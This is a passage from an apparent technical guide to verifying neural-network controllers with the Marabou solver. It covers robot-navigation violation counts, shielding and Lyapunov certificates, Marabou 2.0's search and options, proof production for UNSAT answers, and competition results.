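| Controllers with a left-right loop, of 260 | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Full-circle queries answered SAT, of those answered | 44.8% | 30.7% | 12.4% |
| Collision violations found by Marabou | 765 | 761 | 600 |
| Collision violations found by a gradient attack | 405 | 671 | 345 |

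In all, 752 controllers violated a collision property and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The two that violated none were both trained with PPO. One was more cautious, never moving forward when an obstacle straight ahead was closer than 88 cm, while the other could do so at slightly over 42 cm.

Marabou timed out on 9.6% of the queries and failed on two because of internal errors. All the timeouts were on full-circle queries, which make up a third of the total, so almost three in ten full-circle queries timed out.

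The gradient attack in the last row follows the slope of the network's outputs towards a violation. This is much faster than verification but can't prove that no violation exists. The attack found 1,421 collision violations, while Marabou found 2,126. Each attack started from the centre of the allowed range and took 40 steps, so an attack with more starting points might have found more violations.

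Amir and colleagues also ran controllers on a physical Turtlebot and report that the ones Marabou had flagged behaved badly. A short video shows some of the collisions and loops. This is good evidence that the counterexamples are not just artefacts of the encoding, but the paper doesn't say how many trials were run or how many violations the robot reproduced.

### How much the violations matter

The high success rates in training are compatible with the high number of violations because Marabou finds an input that causes a failure, however rare. The collision queries let each lidar reading vary separately within its range, and some combinations may never occur in a real room. Amir and colleagues argue that a robot without a map can meet any arrangement of obstacles and therefore any readings. That justifies checking every combination, but it doesn't show how often a violation would happen.

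In a later study, *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues examined the five best controllers from a simpler navigation task. None collided in 100 random trials, yet verification found unsafe inputs for all five. In another measurement, their collision rates ranged from 0.21% to 0.62%, so the unsafe inputs were rare but did occur in simulation.

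A controller that received an UNSAT answer in the Turtlebot study could still collide. To compare algorithms whose outputs have different scales, the researchers counted a collision only if "forward" beat the other actions by a set margin. They chose a margin larger than the gap between the best and second-best action in 75% of sampled decisions. A real robot moves forward whenever that action ranks first, however small the gap, so the true number of violations may be higher than 2,126.

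The loop results also depend on the controllers being deterministic. Reinforce and PPO normally produce controllers that choose actions at random with learned probabilities, but the researchers made these controllers always take the most likely action. A robot that chose at random might leave a loop after a few turns. The researchers acknowledge that for such controllers their method shows only that a violation is possible, not how likely it is, and they leave probabilistic verification to future work.

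The verified networks are also small. The Turtlebot controllers have 32 hidden neurons and Aurora has 48. In the Turtlebot study, the researchers used layers of 16 neurons where earlier work had used 64, because the smaller networks earned similar rewards and were quicker to verify. They expect their method to handle larger networks as verifiers improve, since Marabou can be replaced with a better one. But even with faster solvers, someone will still have to write the constraints that link one step to the next, and a proof is only as reliable as those constraints. The sliding window is easy to write for a robot that turns on the spot among fixed obstacles, but moving forward changes every lidar reading, and none of the loop queries includes a forward step.

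### Later uses

Choosing the best controller isn't enough if almost every controller fails somewhere. Corsi and colleagues combined verification with a shield, a separate program that checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. Running the shield at every step made their simpler navigation task 31 to 40 times slower, so they divided the possible inputs into regions. A sampling tool called ε-ProVe estimated which regions were safe, Marabou checked those regions, and the shield ran only in the rest. This cut the slowdown to between 13 and 22 times. For a version of the robot navigation task, they skipped Marabou to save time, so the safety guarantee there is only probabilistic.

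Another project compared different networks. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) trained several controllers for the same task and assumed that good ones would agree in unfamiliar conditions, while bad ones would each fail in their own way. They connected pairs of networks to the same input and used Marabou with bisection to find the largest possible difference between their outputs. They then repeatedly discarded the quarter of the controllers that disagreed most with the others. Of 16 newly trained Aurora controllers, the method removed all nine that performed badly under heavy data loss. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) extended the work to networks that do arithmetic. They ran every query in Marabou, and only 12 of the 24,000 for Aurora timed out. Networks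 trained on the same data can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are correct.

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) used k-induction to show that within k steps a docking spacecraft either gets closer to its target or slows down. They first retrained the controller with 20 neurons per layer instead of 256 and a reward for more direct flight. Marabou, with Gurobi as its linear programming engine, returned UNSAT in all 71 regions they checked, with k between 1 and 12. This proves that the spacecraft eventually starts moving towards the target, but not that it arrives. Proving arrival would need another property, which they left to future work.

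A full docking takes 50 steps or more on average, and 50 copies of the controller would have 2,000 ReLUs. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, avoided the copies by training another network, V, that assigns a number to every state. V must meet three conditions, in which α is greater than β:

- V is at most β in every starting state.
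- V is at least α in every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, one step of the controller lowers V by at least ε.

Because V has a lower limit, it can't keep falling forever, so the spacecraft must reach the goal. Until then V stays at or below β, so the spacecraft never enters an unsafe state. Marabou, again using Gurobi, only has to check a single step. Whenever it found a counterexample, the researchers retrained both networks on similar states and checked again.

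They chained five controllers, each with its own V, and proved safe docking from anywhere within 11 metres of the target along each axis, compared with only 3 metres for a single controller. The proof took a little over 5.7 hours. It required V to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step, which leaves little room for the solver's rounding errors.

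## Choosing Marabou 2.0's settings and judging its answers

The same query can take Marabou seconds or hours, depending on how users state it and which options they turn on. Version 2.0 changed most of the program, including the default search, and Wu and colleagues measured large gains in speed. But Marabou still uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so anyone who relies on an answer should know how to check it.

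### Entering a query

A standard query needs only two files: the network in ONNX, a common format for exchanging neural networks, and the property in VNN-LIB, a text format for conditions on inputs and outputs. ONNX is now Marabou's main network format. Wu and colleagues expect to phase out older ones eventually, including the TensorFlow format that Amir's extension used to import binarized networks.

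The Python interface suits queries that don't fit into these files. In the July 2026 tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, Isac installs it with `pip install maraboupy` but warns that the online documentation is out of date. The user loads a network and adds constraints one line at a time. For instance, `Q.addConstraint(Var(Y[0]) <= 0.5 * Var(Y[1]))` requires the first output to be at most half the second.

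These constraints can link any variables, such as an input and an output, or variables from two copies of a controller. File formats can be more restrictive. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* includes a benchmark that compares an aircraft controller's output with a linear function of its input. The comparison takes one line in Python, but VNN-LIB could not express it, so the benchmark's proposers added a connection that copies the inputs into the output layer.

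Some networks, such as Decima, are hard to write in ONNX. Decima is a graph neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster, and researchers encoded it by hand through the Python interface. They used Marabou to check that users can't get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. This property held for the vast majority of the job profiles they examined, but not all.

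Matthew Daggitt, a co-author of the Marabou 2.0 paper, announced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025. The VNN-LIB reader described in the paper predates that announcement, so users should check which version of the format their installed copy of Marabou accepts.

### How DeepSoI searches

Reluplex repairs one violated constraint at a time, and each repair can break another. DeepSoI, which Haoze Wu, Aleksandar Zeljić, Katz and Barrett introduced in 2022, adds up the violations of all the piecewise-linear constraints and tries to bring the total down to zero. ("SoI" stands for "sum of infeasibilities".)

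The search begins with a relaxation of each ReLU that requires f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b and puts a sloping upper limit on f. Inside this relaxation, the ReLU constraint holds exactly when f = 0 (the inactive case) or f = b (the active case). The solver picks a case for every ReLU and measures the violation as f for the inactive case or f - b for the active case. The sum of these violations is linear, so a linear programming solver can minimize it. If the minimum is zero, every ReLU constraint holds and the answer is SAT. Otherwise, DeepSoI changes some of the chosen cases, partly at random, and minimizes again.

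Take the absolute-value network from the first worked query, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) with x in [-1, 2], and ask whether y can reach 1.5. The relaxation limits y to x/3 + 4/3, so x must be at least 0.5. The four ways to choose the cases give these totals:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Total violation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | active | y + x | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | y | 1.5 |
| active | active | y | 1.5 |
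| active | inactive | y - x | 0 |

A search that starts in the top row can reach the bottom one by changing one ReLU at a time, and the total falls at each step. The bottom row gives a solution, for example x = 1.5 and y = 1.5, without a case split. (On a query this small, bound tightening would fix both ReLUs first.)

If the total stays above zero, the solver splits on the constraint it estimates has the largest effect on the total and runs DeepSoI again in each case. This case analysis keeps the procedure complete for piecewise-linear networks.

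Splits also take less computation than before. For each ReLU, the program can add a variable a = f - b, which is never negative. The active case is then the bound a ≤ 0, so the solver doesn't have to add an equation or save its whole table of equations before the split. According to Wu and colleagues, this more than halved the running time of the Simplex engine.

### Bounds from the network's structure

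A list of equations doesn't show directly which neurons feed which. Version 2.0 has a network-level reasoner that reconstructs the layers from the constraints, even when the user built the query by hand. In a query about a robot's control loop, for example, it can treat the linked copies of the controller as one long network from the first state to the last.

Once the layers are known, the reasoner can carry bounds from the inputs to the outputs. By default it uses DeepPoly, also called CROWN, which bounds each neuron's value with linear functions of earlier neurons and so preserves information about how neurons depend on each other. Plain intervals lose that information, which is why the interval bounds for the absolute-value network included an output of 3. The reasoner recomputes the bounds at every new point in the search and passes them directly to the solver.

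Users can choose among seven such analyses, four of which need an external linear programming solver. A more precise analysis isn't always faster. In Amir's MNIST experiment, linear programming slightly reduced the number of queries solved. The reasoner works only if the program can reconstruct the network, so an unusual encoding may prevent the reasoner from computing these bounds.

### Dividing the work and adding Gurobi

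The option `--snc` ("split and conquer") divides a query among several processors. By default, Marabou splits input ranges only when there are at most ten of them, which suits the robot-loop queries because they have ten independent values. Halving each range once gives 1,024 smaller queries, each with tighter bounds on many neurons.

In portfolio mode, each processor works on the whole query with a different random seed. This should help most when the user expects a counterexample, because the run can end as soon as one processor finds one. An UNSAT answer still requires one processor to rule out every case by itself.

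Marabou can optionally use Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, to compute tighter bounds or to replace the Simplex engine inside DeepSoI. With `--milp`, Marabou tightens the bounds and then passes the entire problem to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program. Wu and colleagues found that Gurobi and Marabou's own search do well on different queries, so `--milp` is worth trying when the default search stalls.

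None of these options gives a complete search for every kind of network. The main solver can't split curved functions such as the sigmoid into finitely many linear cases. A separate mode refines its approximation of sigmoid and tanh step by step, but as of 2024 it did not cover softmax or products of two variables, both of which occur in transformers.

### What the new version gained in speed

Wu and colleagues ran version 2.0 and an early version of Marabou on 745 queries from four applications: robot loops, haze on photographs of traffic signs, activation patterns in ACAS Xu networks, and explanations of digit classifications. Each run had one processor core, 8 GB of memory and an hour of computing time, and neither version used Gurobi.

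Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263 of those. Its median peak memory was 57 MB, compared with 604 MB for the early version. But on the other 317 queries, over two fifths of the total, the gain was smaller than twofold or version 2.0 was slower. Five of the robot-loop queries show how far the times can differ:

| Answer | Early version | Version 2.0 |
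|---|---|---|
| UNSAT | no answer after an hour | 507.3 seconds |
| UNSAT | 1,036.7 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| SAT | 2,437.7 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| SAT | 0.1 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
| SAT | 0.2 seconds | 43.0 seconds |

Chance matters more in SAT queries because the search stops at the first solution. In the last two rows, the early version must have found one almost immediately. For an UNSAT answer, the solver has to rule out every case, so better bounds and less computation per split help more reliably. The query in the first row belongs to a group of five. The early version solved none of them, and version 2.0 solved each in 6 to 14 minutes.

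The experiment compares whole versions of the program, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from DeepSoI and how much from the network-level reasoner or the splits that take less computation.

### Checking a SAT answer

A user can check a counterexample by running the original network on it in a separate program. The input must meet the query's input condition, and the output the network computes must meet the output condition. The competition's organizers run this check with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and ignore the output values that a verifier reports.

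For a query over several steps, the user also has to check the link between each step and the next. A counterexample that meets a condition by only a tiny margin is worth checking more closely, because rounding in either program could reverse the result.

### Asking for a proof of UNSAT

An UNSAT answer comes with no input to test, but Marabou can produce a proof that a simpler program checks without repeating the search. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this feature in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). The option `--prove-unsat` turns it on.

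Suppose that x + y = 1 and that both variables lie in [1, 2]. The sum is then at least 2, so the equation has no solution within these bounds. The proof is a single multiplier, 1. The checker multiplies the equation by 1, inserts the bounds and finds the contradiction. With more equations, the proof is a list of multipliers that combines them into one equation that the bounds can't satisfy. The Farkas lemma, a classic result about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a list exists whenever the linear constraints have no solution.

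Case splits turn the proof into a tree, with one branch for each case and a contradiction at the end of every branch. Isac and colleagues give an example with two ReLUs:

- b₁ = x₁ - x₂ and f₁ = ReLU(b₁)
- b₂ = -2f₁ and f₂ = ReLU(b₂)
- y = f₂

The query restricts x₁ to [2, 3] and x₂ to [-1, 1] and asks whether y can lie in [0.25, 0.5]. The proof has three branches:

1. If the first ReLU is inactive, b₁ is at most 0. But b₁ = x₁ - x₂ is at least 2 - 1 = 1.
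2. If the first is active and the second inactive, f₂ is 0. But f₂ equals y, which is at least 0.25.
3. If both are active, f₁ = b₁. Multiplying the equation for b₁ by -2, the equation for b₂ by 1 and the equation f₁ = b₁ by -2, and adding the results, gives b₂ = -2x₁ + 2x₂. This is at most -4 + 2 = -2, but an active ReLU needs b₂ ≥ 0.

Marabou builds the proof tree during the search. Whenever it tightens a bound with an equation, it also updates a list of multipliers that derives the new bound from the original equations, so the final proof doesn't have to include every intermediate step. When a bound follows from a ReLU or another piecewise-linear constraint, Marabou adds it to the tree as a lemma with its own proof.

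Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 ACAS Xu queries and produced proofs for the 113 that Marabou answered UNSAT. The proof trees had 1.46 million leaves (the ends of their branches), and the checker accepted more than 99.99% of them. A slower SMT solver that the researchers trusted confirmed the rest, fewer than 150 leaves. All of Marabou's answers were correct, even those with incorrect proofs. A rejected leaf is therefore a reason to investigate a result, not evidence that the network violates the property.

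Proof mode still doesn't work with `--snc`, according to Isac's 2026 tutorial. One workaround is to explore queries in parallel first, then rerun the important ones with proofs on a single processor. As of 2024, proofs covered ReLU, maximum, sign and several other piecewise-linear constraints, but not sigmoid, tanh or softmax.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the result is also only as reliable as the checker. Marabou's checker is part of Marabou. In 2024 Wu and colleagues reported that a separate checker, with precise arithmetic and a formal proof of its correctness, was under development. Even a perfect checker would confirm only that the constraints have no solution, and couldn't detect that the user wrote the wrong property.

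### How verifiers go wrong

Isac and colleagues justified their work on proofs by citing a 2021 study by Jia and Rinard as evidence that existing verifiers contain errors and have numerical problems. In the 2024 competition, α-β-CROWN's developers discovered that Marabou, too, was giving unsound results on a set of vision transformers. For these networks, Marabou computed bounds and then passed the problem to Gurobi, which could return "infeasible", meaning no solution, on queries where the Marabou team expected counterexamples. The team was still looking for a fix when Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) reported the problem in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*.

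Those transformers contain softmax and products of variables, for which Marabou has no proofs. If a proof isn't available, a user can run the query again without Gurobi or try a different verifier. It also helps to check a slightly stricter property than necessary. For example, if an output must stay below 2.5, the user can ask whether it can reach 2.4, so that an UNSAT answer leaves room for small rounding errors.

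### Marabou's place among current verifiers

Marabou came second in VNN-COMP 2023, solving 594 queries to α-β-CROWN's 721, and had the best result of any tool that didn't use a graphics processor. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that it performed clearly worse than tools that did, especially on larger networks, and planned to add graphics processor support to the network-level reasoner.

In 2024 Marabou came third in the competition's main track with 751 points, behind α-β-CROWN with 1,200 and PyRAT with 1,000.8. It solved 1,394 queries, compared with 2,285 for α-β-CROWN. Brix and colleagues also counted 403 Marabou results as incorrect or lacking a counterexample, more than for any other tool. Because this figure combines the two, it doesn't show how often Marabou was wrong. The third place comes from the original ranking, which the organizers later revised because they had penalized two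 other tools, NeuralSAT and CORA, for correct answers in the wrong format.

Marabou isn't among the seven tools ranked in the 2025 competition, which α-β-CROWN won again, so the results don't measure Marabou's speed. An eighth team entered but withdrew, and the organizers don't name it. For a standard robustness query on a large image classifier, α-β-CROWN is the better-supported choice. Marabou's advantage is the range of constraints it accepts, which is also why Vehicle, a language for specifying properties of systems that contain neural networks, uses it as the default verifier.

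### Development since the 2.0 paper

Researchers have recently tried to make proofs smaller and more widely available. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) presents methods for removing parts of a proof that its conclusion doesn't need. The best of these methods made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

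Another project deals with abstraction, in which a verifier replaces a large network with a simpler one that covers all its behaviour. Existing proof-producing verifiers couldn't justify that replacement. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), Elboher, Isac and colleagues divide the task into two proofs. The first shows that the simpler network has the property being verified, and the second shows that it covers the original network's behaviour. An existing verifier can supply the first, and they propose a method for the second. They describe the work as preliminary.

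Proofs may also speed up the search. In 2024 Wu and colleagues were adding conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers. When a combination of cases leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which cases caused it and avoids combining those cases again. Isac and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that the solver could use proofs to find these cases, since the multipliers show which equations and bounds a contradiction depends on.

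Wu and colleagues also planned to let users add and remove constraints between queries without starting again. This would help applications that run many similar queries, such as searching for a set of inputs that alone determines a network's decision, as Amir and others did for robot navigation in 2023. The search checks, for each input, whether the decision could change if that input were free to vary, so successive queries differ very little.

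Amir's applied work with the group also includes veriFIRE, a project on an industrial system that detects wildfires. He was first author of its 2023 paper. The applications Isac lists in his Marabou tutorial include a 2026 case study by Refaeli and others on consistency properties of the same kind of system.
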